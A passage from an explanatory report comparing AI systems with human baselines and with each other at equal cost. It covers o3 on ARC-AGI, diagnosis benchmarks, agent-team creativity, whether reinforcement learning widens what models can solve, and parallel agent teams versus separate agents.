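| Tokens per semi-private puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The costs are based on a later OpenAI price list because the o3 preview never went on sale. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. With six attempts, o3 cost about five times as much as a person, and with 1,024 attempts, about 900 times as much. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compared the text o3 wrote for one puzzle to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and said his ten-year-old could solve such a puzzle in a couple of minutes.

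Making 170 times as many attempts roughly halved the share of semi-private puzzles left unsolved, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Each additional solved puzzle cost about $38,000.

Whether o3 beat people depends on how the people's answers are counted. In the *H-ARC* study, the average person solved about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles with up to three tries, so o3 was well ahead even with only six attempts. But the study's pooled human score of 98.8%, on a wider set of puzzles, is higher than o3's score with 1,024 attempts. Even with that many attempts, o3 failed to solve about 9% of the public puzzles, although people find them straightforward.

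OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, so some of its skill may have come from practice on the format. ARC Prize did not know how o3 searched for answers, but speculated that another model probably guided the search. The number of attempts cannot explain most of the improvement over earlier models, since GPT-4o had scored 5% and ARC Prize saw no way for GPT-4 to reach o3's level with more computation alone. However, a large ensemble of much cheaper programs from a public contest scored 81% on a private set of puzzles, close to the o3 preview's results.

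Newer models have since far outperformed the preview. They also do well on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version on which ARC Prize expected o3 to score under 30%.

### Five copies of GPT-4 take a medical exam

Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, gave five copies of GPT-4 a set of 325 multiple-choice questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. If all five chose the same answer, the system accepted it. Otherwise a facilitator, also GPT-4, summarised their reasons, asked a question about the disputed point and had all five answer again, repeating this until they agreed.

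A majority vote on the first answers was right on 298 questions (91.7%), and the group's final answer was right on 308 (94.7%). At least one copy had started with the right answer on 315 questions, so discussion recovered 10 of the 17 correct answers that voting had missed. When all five copies started out wrong, the group never reached the right answer. On seven of those questions, all five gave the same wrong answer at the start, and no discussion took place.

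The study did not test a single copy answering the facilitator's questions alone, so part of the gain may have come from a second chance to think rather than from the other copies. GPT-4 had to answer every question at least five times instead of once, and disputed questions took an average of 2.4 to 4.1 rounds, depending on the part of the exam.

The study shows that discussion beat voting among copies of one model, but no people took the test, so it does not show that the group beat doctors. A licensing exam also differs from a doctor's daily work, because it tests whether someone is ready to practise and includes the correct diagnosis in a list of options.

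### Difficult diagnoses

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, introduced a test closer to real diagnosis. It uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are hard and instructive. The person or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must ask questions and order medical tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers, and another judges the final diagnosis. The estimated price of the visits and tests is also added up.

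Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the work. The ensemble version runs several panels independently and has another panel choose among their diagnoses.

| | Correct diagnoses | Medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
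| 21 physicians, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| One panel using o3 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| One panel using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Ensemble of panels using o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Running the models cost around 15 cents per case, which was negligible by comparison. A single panel did not improve o3's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the ensemble did. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel than o3 did. The panel more clearly helped o3 by making it order fewer expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about this early and reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795. Without the panel, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

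The physicians worked under restrictions they would not face in a clinic. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, partly because the cases are published online. Seventeen of the 21 were primary care doctors and the other four were hospital generalists, who might normally refer such patients to a specialist. The study set no time limit but told them to complete as many cases as possible. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

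The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the table's AI figures cover all 304. This difference matters less because the AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases. The use of an automated judge also matters less, because it agreed well with human doctors and was usually too strict when they disagreed. None of the patients was healthy, which is a more important limit because the test could not show how often the system would diagnose disease in a healthy patient.

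### Ideas from model teams and human teams

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 ideas from 114 human teams. Teams had three or six members and worked on six problems. Some were practical, such as plastic waste and staff turnover, and others were deliberately odd, such as a pandemic of people saying sorry.

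Five people rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from, and the creativity score was the product of the two ratings. The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151. Nearly all of the difference came from novelty, where the AI teams scored 0.532 and the human teams 0.309, while usefulness was about the same. The raters judged descriptions of the ideas, which nobody tried out.

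Single agents scored between 0.253 and 0.306, and whether a team did better depended on its method. GPT-4.1 teams that generated and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.212, below a single GPT-4.1 agent. Teams that repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones scored 0.308. The method made little difference for o3 with a high reasoning setting, perhaps because the model already compares alternatives before it answers.

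Six agents did no better than three, and the same was true of people. Giving the agents different personas changed the balance between novelty and usefulness but not the overall score.

### How much the extra agents added

The studies of diagnoses and ideas scored people, a single model and a group of agents on the same scale. The last column shows how much of the group's lead over people the single model had on its own.

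| Test | People | One model | Best group | Lead already held by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, o3 | 19.9% | 78.6% | 85.5% | 89% |
| Ideas, GPT-4.1 | 0.151 | 0.253 | 0.298 | 69% |
| Ideas, o3 with low reasoning | 0.151 | 0.289 | 0.345 | 71% |
| Ideas, o3 with high reasoning | 0.151 | 0.306 | 0.345 | 80% |

Between a tenth and a third of each lead therefore came from working as a group. For ideas, the true share is probably lower, because Hu and colleagues tried several ways of running a discussion and compared the best one with single agents, which produced 30 ideas per model. The best of several options tends to look better than it is. For o3 with high reasoning, the team's advantage was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

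### Conditions for a fair comparison

People also do better with several tries or with help from others, so comparing a group of agents with one person mixes the effect of AI with the effect of numbers. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI system should be compared with a single physician or with a hospital's team of generalists and specialists. By a rough calculation, a team of seven generalists might do about as well as o3 alone. If each had an independent 20% chance of diagnosing any case, at least one of them would be right on 79% of the cases, though someone would always have to recognise the right diagnosis. Seven would not be enough if the same cases are hard for all of them, while a team with the right specialists might need fewer people.

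If only the best result counts, both sides should also produce the same number of results. The top-rated AI idea scored 0.77 and the top human idea 0.48, but there were 13 times as many AI ideas. Even if both sets had come from the same normal distribution, the best of the 4,541 AI ideas would beat the best of the 341 human ideas by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. Comparing the top 5% of each set largely avoids this problem, and the AI teams led that comparison by 0.53 to 0.37.

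Which people are chosen as the human baseline matters as much as how many there are. The best physician diagnosed 41% of the cases, twice the average but still fewer than GPT-4o. In software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The same agent could therefore look competitive with a skilled programmer or far behind one, depending on whether the programmer already knew the code.

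Finally, someone or something has to recognise the winning attempt. On RE-Bench, the scoring program did this for both agents and experts. Microsoft's ensemble had to choose a diagnosis without knowing the answer, so a user could have obtained its 85.5% score. The top 5% of ideas is closer to coverage, because five human raters had to read all of the ideas to find it. A company that wanted one good idea from thousands would have to pay people to read them all or trust a model to do it.

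The forecasting contest between ten bots and ten professionals met most of these conditions, and it was also the comparison in which AI had no measurable lead.

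## Sampling a weaker model or training a better one

Instead of running a model many times on every problem, a developer can train it to succeed more often on the first attempt. For problems with checkable answers, the usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only helps it solve the same problems in fewer attempts. They compared each trained model with its base model, the version before this training.

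### Learning from rewarded attempts

A common version of the training, called GRPO, repeats four steps:

- The model makes several attempts, often eight, at each problem in a batch.
- A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise.
- The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
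- It adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of positive-scoring attempts more likely and the text of negative-scoring attempts less likely.

Nobody shows the model a worked solution. It can only learn from what its own attempts happen to contain.

### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

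The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-7B solved as it was trained on 2,000 competition problems. It covers both those problems and 821 similar ones not used in training.

| Training steps | Practised, 1 attempt | Practised, 256 attempts | New, 1 attempt | New, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
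| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the new problems, single-attempt success nearly tripled, while coverage, the number solved within 256 attempts, fell by about 43. Most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, when coverage had dropped by only about seven problems, which could be chance. After that, the model improved mainly on its training problems. By step 450 it had trained on each of them about 29 times, so some of the lost coverage may come from training too long on a small set.

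Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more likely to produce solutions that its base version could already reach. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and training raises this to 50% on six problems in ten but lowers it to zero on the rest. Single-attempt success rises from 10% to 30%, but with nine or more attempts per problem the base model solves more than the trained model, which can never get past 60%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses seen in real models to problems that the base model solves only rarely. Trained models still solve the easy problems, and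 there is little ability to lose on problems that the base model never solves.

The trained model's less random output explains only part of its loss in coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The crossing still appears with newer models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its coverage at 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

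### Twenty-nine problems that training fixed

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, solved after training but had failed before it in a single attempt at temperature zero. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

| Attempts by the base model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
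|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model could therefore already reach the right answer to every problem that training appeared to have made solvable. But these problems were not very hard for it, since a random attempt succeeded almost a quarter of the time. The result shows that one failed attempt is poor evidence that a model can't solve a problem. It doesn't show what training does for problems with a success rate of one in a thousand.

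Some of the apparent gain from training also came from the model learning to format its answers. In another of Du and colleagues' experiments, an answer earned a reward only if the model put it inside a required marker. The base model solved one problem about DVDs correctly but failed only because it left out the marker. After brief training, the share of answers that were both right and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy without the marker requirement rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Longer training raised accuracy without the marker requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%.

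### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The first objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts and a 6% chance within 64. A base model whose flawed attempts produce many different answers can benefit more from lucky guesses than a trained model that keeps giving the same answer.

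*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. With enough attempts, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, which checks only final answers. When an attempt counted only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended.

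Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose that half of the attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so attempts with sound reasoning score on average 0.35 above it and the others 0.35 below. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though nobody checks the reasoning itself.

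The stricter count has a weakness, because a language model with eight billion parameters judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times, and the result held even when a solution counted only if it passed every check. But a judge that accepts only complete reasoning may also reject solutions in which the base model skipped a step. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which has many physics problems unlike those used in training.

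Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Of the hardest AIME problems, five of six did, excluding one unclear case. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where random guesses practically never pass the tests. Guessing probably inflates the base models' AIME scores, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

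### Rare successes and practical impossibilities

Training can raise a model's single-attempt score in two different ways. It can make a rare success dependable, for example by raising the chance of solving a problem from 2% to 90%. The base model can match this with 114 attempts, provided that someone can recognise the right answer. Training can also bring a problem within reach that the base model would almost never solve, for example by raising the chance from one in a billion to 10%. The base model would need about 105 million attempts to match this, which is too many to be practical.

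For the first kind of change, the choice between sampling and training depends largely on how much computation each requires. The 450 training steps in the table above took about 461,000 attempts, enough to try 1,800 problems 256 times each, plus the computation for updating the model. Training is therefore more attractive to someone who has many similar problems or who can't check answers when using the model.

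Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty with the second kind, because if all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this with a small number of worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they sampled a model up to 256 times per problem, then picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it did not solve at all. The model first trained on the teacher's solutions to these twenty problems, then practised by reinforcement learning on problems chosen to suit its current ability.

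Across five models and three benchmarks, coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models had left 538 problems unsolved, and 226 of these became solvable. The total number unsolved fell only to 350, so the models must also have stopped solving 38 problems that they could solve before.

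More sampling might have solved some of the 226 problems. A problem with a 0.5% chance of being solved per attempt has a 28% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, and a second batch would probably solve it. The teacher's solutions matter more for the dispute because they gave the models something that their own attempts did not contain. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raises coverage at every number of attempts. The curriculum result shows that a few such solutions may be enough when reinforcement learning follows, but it does not show that reinforcement learning alone would have been enough.

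The average of −0.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning also combines very different results. Qwen3-8B's coverage of the 2025 AIME problems rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH-500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests that studies often disagree because their base models differ in how well they already suit the task.

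### Early and late training

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that the same training can first narrow a model's reach and later widen it. In their analysis, the average push that training gives to a choice is proportional to

π · A

where π is the model's current probability of making that choice and A is how much better than average the choice turns out. A rare choice gets only a small push, however good it is.

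Suppose a model can start a problem in three ways. It picks a poor method 50% of the time, a decent one 49% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, and these succeed 10%, 60% and 90% of the time. The average success rate is about 35%, so both better methods are above average, but training pushes the model towards the decent one 22 times as strongly. As the decent method becomes more common, it can displace the best one. Once the poor method has almost disappeared, the average approaches 60%, so the decent method is no longer above average. The best one still is, so its probability begins to grow when the model happens to try it.

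This would explain why longer training sometimes helps. The survey reports that one long training run, ProRL, kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but levelled off on others. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, however, coverage was still falling at step 450. The theory does not predict when the second stage should begin, and it may never begin if the best method is too rare to appear in training.

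### Agents that take many steps

Evidence that training widens the range of problems a model can solve is more consistent for agents than for models that answer in one go. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of texts. They gave the base and trained versions 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt.

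| 100 questions of each kind | Base model solved | Trained model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The differences are small. Across both kinds of search question, the model gained ten questions and lost two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Training on expert demonstrations for the same practice questions lowered the score on the last kind to 73, so the benefit did not come simply from seeing more examples.

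In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent's best result from two attempts was better than its base model's best from sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the base model could catch up with more, because base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to do so.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. The trained agents did not generally choose better individual actions. From the same position, one trained agent chose the better action only 47% of the time in a programming task and 43% in a simple navigation game, but these rates were 67% and 66% after the researchers deliberately inserted a mistake.

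Better recovery from mistakes can matter a great deal over a long task. An agent that makes a mistake on 10% of steps and can't repair any completes twenty steps 12% of the time. If it makes mistakes just as often but repairs two-thirds of them, it completes the twenty steps 51% of the time. A base model may be able to take each action in a successful run and still almost never complete the whole run.

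Zhu and colleagues measured this on command-line tasks. The base model gave the trained agent's individual actions probabilities not far below those it gave its own actions. But the trained model was on average about 10^99 times as likely as the base model to produce the exact text of one of the trained model's successful runs. This ratio overstates the difference in ability because it includes the wording of the agent's reasoning, and the base model might solve the same task in other words.

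When Zhu and colleagues allowed the agents only a few turns, the trained agents' lead shrank, and on some tasks the base model did better.

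## A hundred agents, alone or in small teams

A developer who has a fixed model and can run it a hundred times on one task must decide whether the agents should work separately or together. Separate agents give a hundred attempts to choose from, while members of a team can build on what the others find. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise they call parallel agent teams. They ran several small teams with no contact between them and kept the best team's result.

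### Ten teams of ten

The main experiment used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 12 tasks in which a program scored every solution. The tasks included writing fast kernels for graphics chips, filling gaps in a Lean proof, finding the source of groundwater pollution, designing a stiff beam and solving a computer-security problem. Each agent had its own workspace and 12 hours, or 6 hours on the security problem. On most tasks, it could submit solutions throughout and see their scores.

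Members of a team also shared a forum, where they could post results and read one another's posts whenever they liked. Nobody managed them or gave them roles. A team's score was the best score any member achieved.

The table shows six of the tasks. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | One agent, average | Best of 10 agents | One team of 10, average | Best of 100 agents | Best of 10 teams |
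|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Lean proof | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Attention kernel | 7.27 | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Ad placement | 62.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Decoding kernel | 0.72 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, by an average of 27%. Without the Lean proof, that average falls to 12%. Wang and colleagues had only about ten teams and a hundred separate runs per task, so they were comparing the best run on each side, and one lucky team could decide the result. The comparison at 50 agents is more reliable because it averages over many possible selections of five teams and of 50 separate agents. Teams led on 11 of the 12 tasks in that comparison.

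Ten teams of ten scored 8 to 30% higher than one team of 100 on the four tasks where both were tried. On all four, the single team also scored lower with 100 members than with 64. This evidence is thin, because each task had at most two runs at each of those two sizes. In these large teams, the forum's index also listed only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones. The results don't rule out success by large groups that are organised differently, such as the thousands of agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

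Teams of ten did not always do best. On node classification, where an agent trains a program to label the points of a network, two teams of 50 agents both reached the maximum score of 100. Twenty teams of five reached only 77.6, a lower score than 100 agents achieved working separately.

### Mean plus spread

A short calculation explains much of this. Suppose the scores of single attempts are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then the expected best score from N independent attempts is μ plus σ times the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

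That largest draw should lie near the level u that one draw in N exceeds. For large u, the chance of exceeding u is about e^(−u²/2) / (u√(2π)). Setting this equal to 1/N and taking logarithms gives

u²/2 + ln u + ½ ln(2π) = ln N

When N is very large, the first term on the left dominates, so u is about √(2 ln N), and the expected best score is about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The approximation is too high for practical numbers of attempts because it drops the two smaller terms. For ten attempts it gives 2.15 standard deviations above the mean, while the exact value is 1.54. For a hundred it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51. Wang and colleagues therefore used exact values for their predictions, but the formula still describes roughly how the best result grows with the number of attempts.

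The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so adding more separate agents soon brings little further improvement. By the exact values, 20 agents achieve 74% of the gain that 100 agents achieve over a single agent, and 50 achieve 90%. In the experiment, 20 agents achieved 60 to 94% of the 100-agent gain, depending on the task, and 50 achieved 81 to 100%.

A team of k agents uses up k attempts' worth of the budget. If B is the total number of agents, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and spread of team scores, the expected best is about

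μₖ + σₖ√(2 ln(B/k))

Dividing 100 agents into teams of ten reduces the number of attempts from 100 to 10, which lowers the expected best score from 2.51 to 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If teams and single agents have the same spread, teams need a mean only 0.97 standard deviations higher to make up for having fewer attempts. With 1,000 agents, teams of ten need a mean 0.73 standard deviations higher. One team of 100 makes a single attempt, so its expected score is its mean, and variation between such teams doesn't raise it.

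On node classification, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The predictions are

- 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 for the best of 100 agents
- 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 for the best of ten teams

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. If the normal distribution still applied that far from the mean, it would take more than 1,500 separate agents to reach 92.

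The calculation correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. On the other three, it predicted that separate agents would win, but the teams did. The means and spreads came from the same runs as the best scores, so this is partly a check of whether the scores follow a normal distribution. On ad placement, some agents failed badly, which raised the standard deviation to 17.9. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the calculation allowed for equally extreme successes. It predicted that the best of 100 agents would score 107 on a scale that stops at 100, but the actual figure was 77.3.

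### A stronger model that varies less

Wang and colleagues also compared the small model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. They calculated the small model's cost from its share of the graphics chips, about $18 per agent on most tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from its tokens at list prices. A team of ten small-model agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

Teams of the small model scored higher than five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks at the same cost. On node classification, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent averaged 83.0 and the best of five reached 84.6, while three teams of the small model reached 86.9 for the same price. The stronger model started higher, but its scores varied so little between runs that repeating them didn't help much. The 1.6-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

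GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the other four tasks. Its mean was higher on groundwater pollution and ad placement, and its scores varied more widely on the attention kernel. It led only narrowly on balancing work across graphics chips, 0.78 to 0.77. Charging the small model by tokens instead would have put it ahead on six of the eight tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran only as separate agents, so the comparison doesn't show what teams of the stronger model could do for the same money.

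DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger open model, benefited less from teams. Its teams did better than its agents working alone at every budget on three of eight tasks, about the same on three and slightly worse on the Lean proof. On the security problem, both eventually reached the maximum score.

### What the agents gained from one another

A team of ten makes ten attempts, so part of its advantage over one agent comes from repeated sampling. Comparing the team with the best of ten separate agents is a fairer test of communication, and one team won that comparison on 8 of the 12 tasks. On the attention kernel, the average team of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents. On the decoding kernel, almost every attempt failed, which left the agents with little to share, and the average team did worse than the best of ten.

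The forum also spread solutions quickly. In one nine-agent run on groundwater pollution, one agent found a new solution and six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes. Eight of the nine ended with the same score. Wang and colleagues suggest that such copying helps a small team but makes a large one settle on a single approach too early. Running separate teams limits the damage, because a mistaken consensus in one cannot spread to the others.

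Teams did worse on the three tasks reported when the forum was replaced with a manager who assigned all the work and received all the reports. On groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams with a forum averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for instructions and learned of one another's findings only through the manager.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, September 2026) found similar benefits with agents that kept a shared log. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to work out each level's rules and goals without instructions. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents completed 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the teams took 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. The gain came from only four of the 25 games. On one of them, none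 of 64 separate agents succeeded, but 65% of the teams did. The benchmark is easy for newer models, so the result is about how a weaker model can gain from communication.

Park and colleagues explain the gain as a saving of time at each stage. Suppose that a task has two stages, and that one agent would need one hour for the first and five for the second, while another would need four and two. Working separately, each takes six hours. If they share the first success, the pair takes one hour plus two, or three in total. In general, let Xᵢⱼ be the time that agent i needs for stage j. The fastest separate agent finishes after

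minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ

and an ideal team finishes after

Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

A team that shares each success never takes longer than the fastest of the same number of separate agents, and with many stages it can take much less time. If an agent has the same constant chance of success per unit of time at every stage, its total time over 100 stages has a standard deviation of only 10% of the mean. The fastest of ten separate agents would then take about 15% less time than average, while an ideal team of ten would be ten times as fast as a single agent. This assumes that the team's agents can verify each success, pass it on without losing time and then continue with different ideas, since ten agents pursuing the same idea progress no faster than one.

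Three agents developed a program for packing irregular pieces into a box through this kind of relay. The first proposed placing each piece where it touched the most others, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. The second rebuilt the method from the first agent's message and made it fast enough for a much fuller search. The third extended it to count contact with the walls. The team scored 0.945, the best result from 20 teams of three. The best of 60 agents working separately, with the same total working time as the 20 teams, scored 0.883.

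### Studies that equalise the budget

Many earlier reports of successful teams compared them with a single run, which ignores the effect of extra computation. In November, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies, crediting a team only if it beat an alternative that used at least as many resources. The team's advantage was ruled out if an alternative matched it with no more resources. Teams had beaten one run at temperature zero in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against repeated samples from one model.

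Debates are more expensive than the number of agents suggests, because each agent also reads the others' answers. If K agents debate for T rounds, reading only the previous round's messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)·K(K − 1)·r

separate samples, where r is the answer's share of a single sample's tokens. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 20 samples. In one of the audited studies, a single run averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5% and a simple vote among their first answers 74.7%. The vote takes place before any debate, so the extra rounds cost more and made the answers worse.

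The broadest controlled comparison is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and agent organisation with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. In their preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the effect of teamwork ranged from an 80.8% relative improvement on financial analysis to a 70% loss on planning in a game. The financial questions split into separate parts, while each step of the game plan constrained the next.

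A single agent's success rate was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Once that rate exceeded about 45%, adding agents usually lowered performance. Predictions based on this threshold were correct in 94% of validation cases on two software benchmarks. Kim and colleagues present the threshold as a practical rule rather than a general law. Their full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

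A simple model of conversation suggests one reason for such a threshold. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that accuracy then moves towards

a / (a + b)

If a is 20% and b is 10%, discussion helps agents that start below 67% accuracy and harms those that start above it. The 45% figure may not apply elsewhere, because a and b depend on the task and on how well agents can recognise a better answer.

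*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. The single agent and each team had the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens spent on reasoning before the answer. The table gives average accuracy over three model families and two benchmarks.

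| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Agents in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models barely reasoned. With larger token budgets, the single agent performed best, although debate nearly matched it by 10,000 tokens.

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason based on the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can read and M the messages that other agents produce from C. Then

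I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models are not ideal readers. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, agents working in sequence did better than a single agent, perhaps because splitting the work helped them filter out the noise.

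*At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, September 2026) tested a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. All three used the same seven-billion-parameter model. An automatic search improved their prompts, with the same limit on model calls for the team as for a single agent. The team then completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The search had left the planner's and critic's special prompts empty, and neither role changed what the executor did. A test of this size could miss a moderate benefit. On a shopping benchmark, the team scored lower than the single agent, at 0.185 against 0.245. Neither difference was statistically significant.

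### Teams that write software

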